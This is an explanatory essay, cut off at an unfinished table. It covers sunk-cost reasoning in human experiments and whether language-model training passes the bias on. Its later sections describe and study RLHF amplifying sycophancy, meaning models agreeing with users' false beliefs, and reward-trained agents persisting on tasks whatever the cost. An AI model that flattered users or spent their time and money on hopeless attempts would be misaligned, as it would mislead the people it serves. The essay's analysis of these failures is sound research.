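# Sunk-cost reasoning in language models, and whether training passes on human decision biases

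## Sunk costs, the human evidence and how language models are trained

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has been spent and cannot be recovered. In standard economic theory, sunk costs should not affect a decision, because they are the same whichever option is chosen. People often consider them anyway, for example when they sit through a bad film because they paid for the seat, or stay in a bad job because the training took a year. The best-known public case is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that the British and French governments kept funding after officials had privately concluded that it would fail commercially. Some writers call sunk-cost reasoning the Concorde fallacy.

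Researchers have recently begun to ask whether sunk-cost reasoning also occurs in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from text that people wrote, and developers then adjust them towards answers that people prefer, so the models could pick up human errors of judgement. Testing for this error requires a clear definition of it, and research on people shows that defining it is harder than it looks.

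A *sunk-cost effect* is a measured increase in the tendency to continue a course of action when the past investment in it is larger, with future costs and benefits held equal. The effect is a *sunk-cost fallacy*, and so an error, only if no legitimate reason explains it. *Escalation of commitment* means investing more in a failing course of action, especially one the decision-maker chose.

### The forward-value rule

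The forward value of an option is its expected benefit minus its expected cost, counted from now on. The rule is to continue only if the forward value of continuing exceeds that of stopping.

Take a company that set aside 10 million dollars to develop a product and has spent 9 million of it. Finishing will cost the last million. Write B for what the company expects to earn from the finished product, and S for what it would get by stopping now, say by selling the equipment. Counted in millions from the first day of the project, the choices come to:

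- continue: B − 1 − 9
- stop: S − 9

Continuing is better when B − 1 − 9 > S − 9. The 9 appears on both sides, so it cancels and leaves B − 1 > S, which is the forward-value rule. The amount already spent would also cancel if it were 90 million or zero.

Suppose the equipment is worthless (S = 0) and the product is expected to bring in 600,000 dollars. Finishing raises the total loss from 9 million to 9.4 million, so the company should stop. If the product is expected to bring in 3 million, finishing cuts the loss to 7 million, so the company should continue, even though starting the project was a mistake. The rule can therefore favor continuing, although people tend to remember it as advice to quit. When the outcome is uncertain, B is an average weighted by probability, so a one-in-five chance of earning 4 million counts as 800,000, which is too little to justify spending the last million.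 If somebody would pay 2 million for the unfinished prototype, then 2 million of the original 9 million was never sunk.

### Theatre seats, ski trips and an unfinished plane

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) reported the experiments that many later tests copy. In their field study, the ticket seller at a university theatre randomly charged the first 60 season-ticket buyers $15 (the normal price), $13 or $8. The researchers excluded six people who had bought as couples and counted the other 54 people's colour-coded ticket stubs after each performance. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays.

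This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Arkes and Blumer split the season in half because they thought the price might matter more in one half than in the other. Over the whole season, the price made no significant difference to the number of tickets used. Gwern's essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes the economist Daniel Friedman and colleagues, who knew of no replication. A $2 discount also lowered attendance as much as a $7 discount, which is odd if the size of the investment drives the effect.

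The more influential experiment used a vignette, a short written situation that ends in a decision. Students imagined that they were president of an airline company that had invested 10 million dollars in a plane that conventional radar cannot detect. When the project was 90% complete, another firm started selling a plane that also escaped radar and was faster and far more economical. Asked whether the company should spend the last 10% of the money, 41 of 48 students said yes (85%). Another 60 students read a version with no past spending, in which an employee suggested using the last 1 million dollars of research funds to develop a plane that radar cannot detect, with the same rival plane already on sale. Of these students, 10 said yes (17%).

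Some of the 68-point gap may be sensible, because the versions differ in more than past spending. In the first, 1 million dollars completes a plane that already has 9 million dollars' worth of work in it. In the second, 1 million has to pay for the entire plane, presumably a poor one. Arkes and Blumer saw this problem and ran the second version again with a budget of 10 million, and again 10 of 60 students said yes. The larger budget removes the concern about a cheap plane, but it makes the remaining cost ten times higher than in the first version. Neither control offers a 10-million-dollar plane for 1 million more, as the sunk-cost version did.

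Their ski-trip question has a different flaw, because many students chose the more expensive trip even when they had paid for neither. In the original version, students imagined that they had bought a 100-dollar ticket for a weekend in Michigan and a 50-dollar ticket for a weekend in Wisconsin, expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, and then found that the dates clashed. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan, apparently because they had paid more for it. In a later variant, students had won a free trip from a radio station and chose between the same two places, knowing what each trip was worth, and 44 of 86 still chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer wanted to know whether it matters whose money is at stake. The answers to the two ski questions did not differ significantly, but answers did differ in a similar test with another vignette, so they drew no firm conclusion. The ski results may mean that a high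 price makes a trip look better, whatever students are told about enjoyment, and that sunk costs explain neither result. The same doubt applies to their often-repeated finding that economics students do no better than others, because they measured it with the ski question.

Arkes and Blumer's cleanest case involves two identical TV dinners. You buy one on sale for 3 dollars, then another at 5 dollars for a friend, who cancels after both have gone in the oven. You can eat only one. Of 89 students, 66 had no preference, 21 picked the 5-dollar dinner and 2 picked the other. Since the dinners are the same, the preference for the more expensive one can only come from the price paid, and Arkes and Blumer attributed it to a wish not to seem wasteful. About a quarter of the students showed this sunk-cost effect, far below 85%. It did them no harm, because either choice gave them the same meal.

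Arkes and Blumer explain the effect with an account that the economist Richard Thaler built on prospect theory, which describes how people feel gains and losses. In this account, each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose that a loss of x feels like −√x, and that a man has a free ticket to a football game in a snowstorm. He is exactly undecided about going, because the discomfort is equivalent to losing 13 dollars and the game gives him √13, or 3.6, of pleasure. If he had paid 12 dollars for the ticket, staying home would feel like −√12, or −3.5, while going would feel like 3.6 − √(13 + 12), or −1.4. He would therefore go, because the same snow hurts less when added to a loss he already feels.

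### Responsibility for a failing investment

The other classic experiment concerns responsibility for a failed investment. Staw had business students play a manager who allocates company funds (*Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a 1974 working paper that a journal published in 1976). Some made the first investment themselves, and others inherited it from a predecessor. Some then learned that the investment had done well and others that it had done badly, and all of them allocated further funds. In Arkes and Blumer's summary, students who felt responsible for a failure put more into the failing option than students put into an option that had succeeded.

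Staw's experiment, which researchers have since rerun on a language model, demonstrates escalation of commitment. It may not demonstrate a sunk-cost effect, because Staw varied who had made the decision and how it had turned out, but not how much had already been spent. Later attempts to replicate it have gone badly. FORRT, a group that tracks replications, lists a failure by Białek and colleagues (2021) and a mixed result by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) in its atlas entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. Arkes and Blumer had found some support for Staw's result. When they described the airline in the third person, so that students no longer imagined running it, the share in favour of finishing the plane fell from 85% to 64%. That was still far above the 5% who approved when the airline had spent nothing.

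### A lottery nobody should keep

Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, define the effect formally and report the cleanest experiment on it. Let P(r) be the probability that a person chooses option X over option Y after sinking an amount r into X. The person shows the effect if P(r) > P(0) for some r above zero, provided that r does not change what X or Y is worth to them. Ronayne and colleagues call the effect a fallacy only if the person also wrongly believes that X is the better option. Few studies check for that belief.

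Their participants counted letters in five blocks of Latin words, with a minute for each block. Those who scored at least 6 points out of 10 earned a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of paying 10 dollars. The researchers then unexpectedly offered to swap it, free of charge, for a ticket with a 20% chance of the same prize. Of the 268 people who had earned their ticket, 62 kept it (23%). To find out how much of this was attachment to a possession, the researchers gave the worse ticket to 197 other people for nothing, and 14 of them kept it (7%). A last group of 25 people had no ticket and chose between the two, and none took the worse one.

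It is hard to justify the choice of the 23% who kept the bad ticket after working for it. The odds were on the screen, swapping was free, and the work had taught them nothing about lotteries. People who had worked for the ticket kept it three times as often as people who had received it as a gift, so ownership alone accounts for about a third of the effect. This is about as close as the human literature comes to isolating the sunk-cost fallacy, and most people who had worked for the ticket did not show it.

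People who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of cognitive reflection, the capacity to override a tempting first answer, were 11 to 12 percentage points less likely to keep the bad ticket. For crystallised intelligence, the store of knowledge that verbal reasoning tests measure, the difference was 17 to 18 points. Fluid intelligence, or abstract problem-solving, did not improve the prediction once crystallised intelligence was accounted for, and openness to experience did not matter. The researchers suggest that the arithmetic is easy for anyone who notices that it is needed, and that experience helps people notice.

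They also offer a questionnaire, the SCE-8, for researchers who cannot run a lottery. Its eight items describe situations such as a Halloween costume that looks better without the stars you spent all week cutting out, a half-painted bedroom, a failing project, a losing investment strategy and a relationship you would not have started if you had known how it would go. Each item presents two actions, and people answer on a six-point scale from one to the other. Total scores can range from 0 to 40, and the 528 participants averaged 9.5.

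Ronayne and colleagues call the scale an appropriate substitute for measuring behaviour. That seems generous, because its correlation with keeping the bad lottery ticket was 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. Each item also has only one version, so someone who stays in an unhappy relationship because of the months already invested gets the same score as someone who stays for the children.

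### When past spending may properly count

A person who continues after spending heavily is not necessarily making a mistake. Past events can change the future value of continuing, and the forward-value rule includes that change.

Time already spent waiting for a bus can be a good reason to keep waiting, because it carries information about how much longer the wait will be. Suppose buses come every 20 minutes and you do not know when the last one left. When you arrive, you can expect to wait 10 minutes. After 15 minutes, you can expect to wait only 2.5 more. McAfee and colleagues (2007), whom Gwern quotes, argue more generally that the size of a past investment is irrelevant to a project's prospects only in the special case where each further unit of effort has exactly the same chance of finishing the job as the one before.

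The best reply is that such information can favour either continuing or stopping. If there is a one-in-ten chance that no buses are running today, waiting 15 minutes without seeing one raises that chance to about 31%, which makes a taxi more attractive. Similarly, a long record of spending without success may mean that a project is nearly done or that nobody understood how hard it was. The past matters only for estimating the odds, so it is irrelevant to someone who already knows them, as the lottery players did.

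Spending may also leave something useful behind. Ronayne and colleagues give the example of learning the violin, where the hours of practice are sunk but make playing more rewarding. Biologists raised the same point in the 1970s. Robert Trivers had proposed that parents favour older offspring because they have invested more in them, and Richard Dawkins and Tamsin Carlisle answered that older offspring simply need less care from then on. Gwern recounts a test by Maestripieri and Alleva (1991), which found that mother mice defended their pups according to the current size of the litter, not the care they had already given. Mothers that had nursed eight pups for eight days, and had lost four a few hours earlier, defended the rest against an intruder no more fiercely than mothers that had only ever had four. Mothers that still had eight fought harder.

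The decision should still depend on how useful the skill or the half-built plane is now, not on the amount spent. A stranger who received it as a gift should make the same decision as the person who paid for it.

Reputation is a harder case. People put more trust in those who honour sunk costs, according to work by Dorison and colleagues (2022) cited in *Sunk cost predictions as theory of mind*, and a manager who abandons a project publicly admits a mistake. Persisting can therefore benefit the manager while shareholders or taxpayers pay for it, so a choice that is rational for the manager can still be an error for them. The argument also applies only when other people are watching. *Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions* offers an explanation that needs no audience, proposing that people who cling to their own inferior solution are protecting their feeling of competence. That may be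 true psychologically, but it doesn't make the choice rational, because almost any mistake could be defended on the grounds that it spares someone's feelings.

There is also a case for a policy of finishing what one starts. Many people discount the future steeply, so they make a sensible plan and then drop it when the work has to be done. Gwern suggests that a reluctance to abandon past work may offset this weakness, and that curing only one of the two biases could leave a person worse off. The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), noted that people who know they honour sunk costs can use the habit by buying theatre tickets in advance to make sure they go. Thomas Kelly, in a 2004 article on acting for the sake of the past, went further and argued that people can reasonably care whether their earlier sacrifices achieve anything.

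A policy can be good generally and still give the wrong answer in a clearly hopeless case. Setting a budget or deadline beforehand protects against giving up too early and also fixes when to stop. As for redeeming sacrifices, Arkes and Blumer recall that some people opposed ending the Vietnam War short of victory because that would waste the lives already lost. This kind of reason grows stronger with every further loss, which is good grounds for distrusting it even if we accept it as a reason.

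### Is the fallacy overdiagnosed?

Gwern uses these considerations to argue more broadly that much of what is called the sunk-cost fallacy in individuals is either a way of learning or simple thoughtlessness, and that nobody has shown it does them much harm. Studies have found that basketball coaches overuse expensive players and that founders keep funding weak companies, but they have not shown that this loses games or money. In two studies of insecticide-treated bed nets in Africa, households used the nets equally whether or not they had paid for them, and in one of these studies the same households showed the sunk-cost effect on hypothetical questions. Scores on sunk-cost questions barely correlate (about 0.13) with a checklist of bad outcomes such as bankruptcy. The convincing examples of disaster come from large organisations, where politics is often a sufficient explanation. For example,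 legal and political obstacles kept Britain and France from cancelling Concorde, regardless of how individual ministers reasoned.

The bed nets are the strongest evidence here, because they show that people can give the textbook wrong answer on paper and still behave sensibly at home. The argument that little damage is visible is weaker, because losses would be hard to trace in the records of a basketball season even if they occurred. The lottery counts against the claim that apparent errors are really learning, since there was nothing to learn and 23% of people still gave up half their chance of winning. Gwern also reports that resistance to sunk costs has little to do with intelligence, but the results of Ronayne and colleagues suggest that this depends on which kind of intelligence a study measures. What remains of the case is a warning that a person or firm's persistence is not evidence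 of the fallacy without a record of what they knew at the time.

Gwern adds that the effect has turned up only in humans, or at most in primates. *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task* is consistent with that claim. The evidence from rodents is disputed and fits less easily.

### How a rational chooser can appear to honour sunk costs

In 2018 Brian Sweis and colleagues reported that mice, rats and humans are all sensitive to sunk costs. The mice and rats ran around a circuit of four "restaurants", each with its own flavour of food. *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay* describes the human version, in which people had half an hour to collect short video clips, each behind a download bar. At each stop, subjects learned how long the wait would be and either accepted it or moved on. If they accepted, they could still give up at any time.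 With the same time left to wait, subjects were more likely to stay to the end the longer they had already waited.

Ott, Masset and colleagues (2022) replied in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents* that a chooser who ignores the past would produce the same pattern. They imagine an economist who queues for coffee before work. How much she wants the coffee varies from morning to morning, and also while she waits. If she is still in the queue after a long wait, it is probably a morning when she badly wants coffee, because on other mornings she would not have joined or would already have left. Time spent in the queue therefore predicts that she will stay, even though she doesn't consider it when deciding. Statisticians call this attrition bias, which arises when those who drop out differ from those who remain.

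Let h be the longest wait a chooser normally accepts, and let the willingness to wait on a given occasion be W = h + N, where N is random. The chooser accepts an offer of O seconds if W > O. Suppose s seconds have passed and r seconds remain, so that O = r + s. The chooser must have accepted the offer to get this far, so N > r + s − h. For a fixed r, this threshold rises as s grows. Longer past waits therefore tend to occur when the chooser is more willing to wait, and so less likely to quit.

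Ott and colleagues simulated a chooser of this kind, with h at 18 seconds and a standard deviation of 5 seconds for N. If the chooser has 10 seconds left and has already waited 5, the offer was 15 seconds, which it accepts about 73% of the time. If it has 10 seconds left and has already waited 15, the offer was 25 seconds, which it accepts only about 8% of the time, when N is unusually high. During the wait, W drifts at random, and the chooser quits if W falls below the time remaining. The program never uses the time already spent, but its behaviour reproduced the pattern that Sweis's group had taken as the signature of sunk costs.

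Redish, Abram and colleagues (2022) replied on behalf of the waiting-task researchers in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions*. They changed the simulated chooser so that it accepted every offer, which reduced the selection on initial willingness, but the pattern stayed as strong as before. They concluded that the pattern came from the quitting rule, which makes leaving harder as time passes, and that this increasing difficulty is what sensitivity to sunk costs means.

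The objection is less damaging than it sounds. A chooser that accepts an offer it does not want will quit almost at once, so those still waiting a few seconds later are again a selected group. Quitting also gets harder in the simulation because less waiting remains, which is what a forward-looking chooser should care about. Redish and colleagues have a stronger argument when they compare the simulation with real animals. For individual mice and rats, it could match the apparent sensitivity to sunk costs only by misestimating how strongly the remaining wait affected quitting. Fluctuating willingness is therefore enough to produce the pattern, but it may not fully explain the behavior of real animals.

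To help settle the matter, Ott and colleagues (2021) propose a change to the experiment in the preprint of their paper. At a random moment during the wait, the offer would be replaced with a new one of random length, so the time left would not depend on the offer the subject first accepted. In simulation, the apparent sunk-cost effect disappeared under this design. It returned when they gave the simulated chooser a real sunk-cost bias, making it slightly more willing to keep waiting for each second it had already waited.

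The same problem may affect the newest human evidence. In *Throwing good effort after bad*, Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) asked people whether to solve a hard sum for a "project" with a stated chance of paying a dollar. Some projects turned out to need a second sum, and participants could then continue or give up. In a laboratory group of 36 people and an online group of 89, 84% and 92% respectively were more willing to take on a sum after an earlier one than when starting fresh. But participants reached the second decision only on projects they had just accepted, so those decisions come disproportionately from moments when they were willing to work. The remaining work also differs, because someone starting fresh may face two sums, while someone at the second decision has one left. Bogdanov and colleagues also compared people who had done an easy first sum with people who had done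 a harder one, which removes the difference in remaining work but not the bias towards moments of willingness. They found no overall difference, and the harder first sum made people more willing to continue only when the next sum was also hard.

### How developers train a language model

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To write, it picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters, which developers set by training, usually in several stages.

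*Pretraining* comes first and uses by far the most text, including web pages, books, forums and computer code. The training program shows the model a passage, checks the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that probability. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The result is a *base model*, which can continue almost any kind of document but has no particular tendency to give helpful responses. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, as if continuing an exam sheet.

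*Instruction tuning* teaches the pretrained model to respond to requests. Developers collect examples of requests with good answers, written by people or by other models, and continue training in the same way, except that the model now learns to predict the answers. The collection is tiny compared with the pretraining text.

In *preference tuning*, raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. In the classic method, developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a score R. They fit it so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B equals 1/(1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B)))). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores 2 points higher, it is about 88%. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting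 too far from the model's earlier behaviour. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Many developers also use other models as raters, and add a round of training on tasks with results a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming.

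## How training could pass on the bias

Sunk-cost reasoning could enter a model at more than one stage of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by people who reason this way. In preference tuning, raters may favour answers that treat past spending as a reason to continue. A model rewarded for finishing tasks may also learn to persist with them, which would look like the human bias without coming from it.

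### The argument from imitation

People act on sunk costs, and their writing records it in memoirs, business histories and forum posts about bad relationships. The argument is that a model that predicts text well must learn what people do in each context. When it makes its own decision, it continues the text as those people would have, so it should keep a failing project going wherever they would.

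Each step is open to doubt. Text is not a representative sample of the decisions people make. Few people write about sitting through a bad film, but economists, journalists and self-help authors have written a great deal about why you should walk out. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, add that editing removes logical errors from books and news articles before they become training data.

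The researchers also tested whether models can predict how people choose, using 9,831 problems in which people had picked one of two gambles. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting those choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule. When it was asked to choose as if it were a participant, the correlation was 0.90. When it answered without reasoning, the correlation fell to 0.28, but its predictions also matched people's real choices less well. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions came closer to people's choices.

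All of these models had been tuned after pretraining, so the experiment can't show which stage made them assume too much rationality. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) separated the two stages in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* by comparing 120 base models with their tuned versions. They gave each model the record of a game up to some decision, then compared the probabilities it assigned to the possible moves with what the human player did. The games involved bargaining, persuasion, haggling over a price and repeated dilemmas about cooperation. Base models predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Tuned models predicted better on games that people played only once (57 comparisons to 14) and on choices between lotteries (62 to 28). Within the bargaining games, tuned models did better in the first round (61 to 32) but worse from the second round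 on (4 to 82).

The researchers think this happens because tuning moves a model towards behaviour that people endorse and away from things they do but would not recommend, such as retaliating. Like retaliation, sunk-cost reasoning depends on history and has few defenders, so base models may carry more of it than the tuned models that the public uses. That is an extrapolation, because none of the games measured the response to past spending, and a model that predicts a person's mistake may not make the same mistake itself.

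### A textbook question or a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a chatbot that has learned how people honour sunk costs will do the same if the Assistant is the kind of character who would. Helpful, professional people have probably heard of the sunk-cost fallacy, and Marks and colleagues cite a finding by Lu and colleagues (2025) that models represent the Assistant internally much as they represent such people.

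Text that condemns the fallacy may also teach a model to avoid it. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Statements that sensible advisers ignore sunk costs could shape a model's advice in the same way.

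The imitation argument therefore leads to opposite predictions for different prompts. If a question looks like a textbook case, the most likely continuation is the textbook answer, but if the prompt sets up a character with money and pride at stake, it is what such a person would do. Let w be the probability that the model in effect assigns to the passage being a textbook exercise. Suppose the project continues in 5% of exercises and 60% of personal stories. The model's rate of continuing is then 0.05w + 0.6(1 − w), which is 10.5% when w is 0.9 and 54.5% when w is 0.1. The same model, with the same knowledge, could thus pass a written test and fail in role-play.

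Early evidence gives the second prediction little support. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports tests of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with several labels, subjects and personas. None produced a sunk-cost effect, whereas the effect in people was about 35 percentage points. These tests may have been too easy, since the text stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. The personas also varied in agreeableness, which is not an obvious cause of the sunk-cost effect. In the bargaining and haggling games, however, richer instructions did not help much either. Base models kept their lead when the prompt asked for a prediction of what a human would do, and when it described an emotional player.

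A model asked to play a stubborn executive may keep funding a doomed project because that fits the character. This behavior would count as the model's own bias only if it also appeared when the prompt didn't call for a stubborn character.

### An earlier case of imitated error

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) makes a similar argument about factual mistakes. It defines an *imitative falsehood* as a false answer that has high likelihood under a model's training text. A model that predicts this text better should make fewer multiplication errors but repeat popular misconceptions more often, because people write them.

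TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 described what a mirror is, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

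Trick wording could have caused the same pattern, especially because Lin and colleagues had discarded some questions that GPT-3 consistently got right. To test this, they turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words, and larger models did better on these versions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. A model family that had not been used to choose the questions showed the same trend. These checks make imitation the most likely explanation, though they cannot rule out a subtler weakness in how the models handled the meaning of the questions.

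GPT-3 repeated these misconceptions even though the truth about most of them was in public text, often on Wikipedia. A model may likewise commit the sunk-cost fallacy even though public text warns against it. But Lin and colleagues expected tuning to help more than increasing model size, and several newer models with additional training methods did score better, though still far below people.

Later work kept the idea but gave reasons to doubt the test. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models do worse, classes the result as "unwanted imitation". *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date. Lin, Chua and Evans released a revised version in January 2025, which *Judging by the Cover* (2026) cites in its work on surface cues that give away the answers in such tests. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval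 Systems* (2026) cites evidence that the questions have leaked into training data, so a high score today may reflect memory of the test rather than a weaker tendency to imitate. The airline vignette, which is much older and at least as famous, has the same problem.

The effect of model size on human-like errors also varies by task. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models from several families a large set of experiments that psychologists and economists had designed for people. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences, but the advanced large models were often rational on tasks about beliefs. It is unclear whether the sunk-cost fallacy is a matter of preference or belief. In Thaler's account, it is a matter of preference, because a further loss hurts less after an earlier one. Under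 the definition by Ronayne and colleagues, it is partly a matter of belief, because the person must wrongly think that the chosen option is better. Increasing a model's size could therefore make the fallacy worse or eliminate it.

### How raters' choices become a model's habits

Preference tuning may strengthen or weaken whatever pretraining leaves behind. The formula that links reward scores to raters' choices, known as the Bradley–Terry model, also works in reverse. If raters choose answer A over answer B in a share p of comparisons, the scores that fit their choices satisfy

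R(A) − R(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Tuning then weighs reward against the penalty for drifting, and a number β sets the size of that penalty. The best solution has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(R / β).

A small β lets the reward dominate, while a large one keeps the model close to where it began.

Suppose a model gives the sunk-cost answer 10% of the time, raters prefer that answer to the alternative in 55% of comparisons, and β is 0.1.

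- The reward gap is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20.
- Tuning multiplies the odds of the sunk-cost answer by exp(0.20 / 0.1), or about 7.4.
- The odds rise from 0.11 (10% against 90%) to 0.83, which is a share of about 45%.

If raters lean the other way by the same margin, tuning divides the odds by 7.4 and the share falls to about 1.5%. In this example, a slight leaning among raters is enough to decide whether the share rises or falls. With β at 1, the same 55% preference would raise the share only from 10% to 12%.

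Whether raters favor sunk-cost reasoning is an empirical question, and there are reasons to expect either answer. When Arkes and Blumer described the airline in the third person, which is roughly a rater's position, 64% of students still wanted to finish the plane. But a rater sees two written answers, and if one explains why the spent money is irrelevant, the point is harder to overlook. Experiments that build the bias into the labels, such as those in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026), cannot show which way real raters lean.

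### When tuning amplifies a behaviour

The worked example treats all sunk-cost answers as equally good, but real ones vary in quality. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a result that allows for this variation. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the classic form of preference tuning, and sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief.

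Let g be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour of interest and 0 if it doesn't. For a given prompt, the change in how often the behaviour occurs is

Cov(g, exp(R / β)) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(R / β), and both the average and the covariance are over the answers the model gave before tuning. (Their β is the inverse of the one here.) The behaviour becomes more common exactly when it goes along with a high value of exp(R / β) among the old answers.

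If the behaviour had a share q before tuning, the change also equals q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, where m₁ is the average of exp(R / β) among answers that show the behaviour and m₀ is the average among the rest. In the worked example, q is 0.1, and setting the alternative's score to zero makes m₀ equal to 1, m₁ about 7.4 and Z about 1.64. The change is then 0.09 × 6.4 / 1.64, or 35 percentage points, which raises the share from 10% to 45%, as before. When a model almost always gives the same answer, q(1 − q) is close to zero and tuning has few other answers to reweight. A model that never gives the sunk-cost answer will not learn it this way.

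With very light tuning, the direction of change depends only on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. Heavier tuning gives more weight to the best answers of each kind, which can reverse the direction. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia also prove that winning most comparisons does not guarantee a higher average reward. Suppose nine in ten sunk-cost answers win 60% of their comparisons with the alternative, while the rest are so bad that they win only 1%. Raters then choose the sunk-cost answer 54% of the time, but its average reward is 0.09 lower than the alternative's, because losing 99% of comparisons implies a reward 4.6 below the alternative's. Sufficiently light tuning would make sunk-cost answers slightly rarer. Tuning with β at 0.1 would raise them from 10% to about 85%, because the bad ones disappear and the better ones become more common. The raters' overall preference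 therefore reliably predicts the direction of change only when the answers within each kind are much alike.

These results assume unlimited comparisons and tuning that finds the exact optimum. Turning raters' choices into rewards also requires a single score for each answer that explains all the choices. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no such scores exist. Training then passes on the raters' leaning only if it is large enough to outweigh the error in fitting the scores.

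The researchers tested how often reward models favour sycophancy, using trivia questions in which the user either included a wrong guess or challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Results were similar for three reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

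They then had a separate model write N answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and decreased on the others. This agrees with the theory but is a weak test, because they used the same reward model to sort the prompts and pick the answers. A model tuned with a standard reinforcement-learning method was also more sycophantic than the version it started from, which is stronger evidence. The share of 30% to 40% is somewhat uncertain. The researchers used different instructions to produce agreement and correction, so the reward models may have been responding partly to tone, and the study did not control for length.

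The researchers also derive a remedy from the theory, but do not test it. The remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of every answer that shows the behaviour, just large enough to bring the behaviour back to its frequency before tuning. In the worked example the penalty is 0.20, equal to the full reward gap. Applying the penalty requires a detector for the behaviour, which for sunk costs would have to distinguish continuing because of a past expense from continuing for a good reason.

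### From agreeing with users to honouring sunk costs

The covariance formula holds for any fixed reward and any behaviour that can be scored between fixed limits, so it applies unchanged to sunk-cost reasoning. But the argument also needs evidence that reward models favour sunk-cost answers, which the sycophancy experiments don't provide.

A model shows a sunk-cost effect if it recommends continuing more often when money has already been spent than when it hasn't, so advice to continue is not enough by itself. Researchers often measure such a difference with a *bias score*, which compares a model's answers to two versions of a question that differ only in the feature meant to trigger the bias. Suppose raters like perseverance and prefer "continue" in 55% of comparisons, whether or not anyone has spent money. If the model initially recommended continuing 10% of the time in both versions, tuning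 raises both shares to 45% and the bias score stays at zero. If it initially recommended continuing 10% of the time after a past investment and 5% without one, tuning raises the shares to 45% and 28%. Raters who pay no attention to sunk costs can therefore still magnify a small bias from pretraining, in this case raising the bias score from 5 to 17 points.

Sycophancy could produce sunk-cost answers more directly. A user who writes that they have put two years into a business and can't bear to close it clearly wants to continue, and a model that tells users what they want to hear will advise them to do so. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that the tendency towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person's misconceptions then affect the ratings. This would apply to an owner who rates advice about their own failing shop.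 A test could separate sycophancy from sunk-cost reasoning by having the user mention the same two years but say that they are eager to quit. A sycophantic model would then recommend quitting, while a model that honours sunk costs should still lean towards carrying on.

### Persistence from rewards for finishing

Suppose that a model is trained on programming tasks checked by computer, with no human judging the results. A program earns 1 point if it passes its tests and 0 otherwise, and after several failures a further attempt has a 20% chance of passing. Trying again then earns 0.2 points on average, while stopping earns 0. With β at 0.1, this gap multiplies the odds of trying again by about 7.4, as the 55% leaning did, so a model that tried again 10% of the time before training would do so 45% of the time afterward.

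If training doesn't penalise extra attempts, trying again has a higher expected reward than stopping whenever there is any chance of success. A model that keeps trying is then following the forward-value rule correctly for the reward it received. The habit becomes an error when somebody uses the model where each attempt takes money or time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia similarly regard a bias towards bad behaviour under rewards from automatic checkers as a fault in how developers specified the reward.

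This habit need not be a sunk-cost effect, because the model would try again just as readily early on as after 50 failures. But training could still teach a model to treat past effort as a good sign. Developers usually choose training tasks that have a solution, so an agent (a model that acts over many steps with tools) that has already done a lot of work is often close to finishing. If the agent learned this pattern, it would become more persistent the more it failed on a task with no solution. The cause would be a sensible estimate applied where it no longer holds, though an observer might easily mistake the behavior for the human fallacy.

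### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations differ in when the effect should appear and in what should change it.

| | Imitation of text | Raters' preferences | Reward for finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
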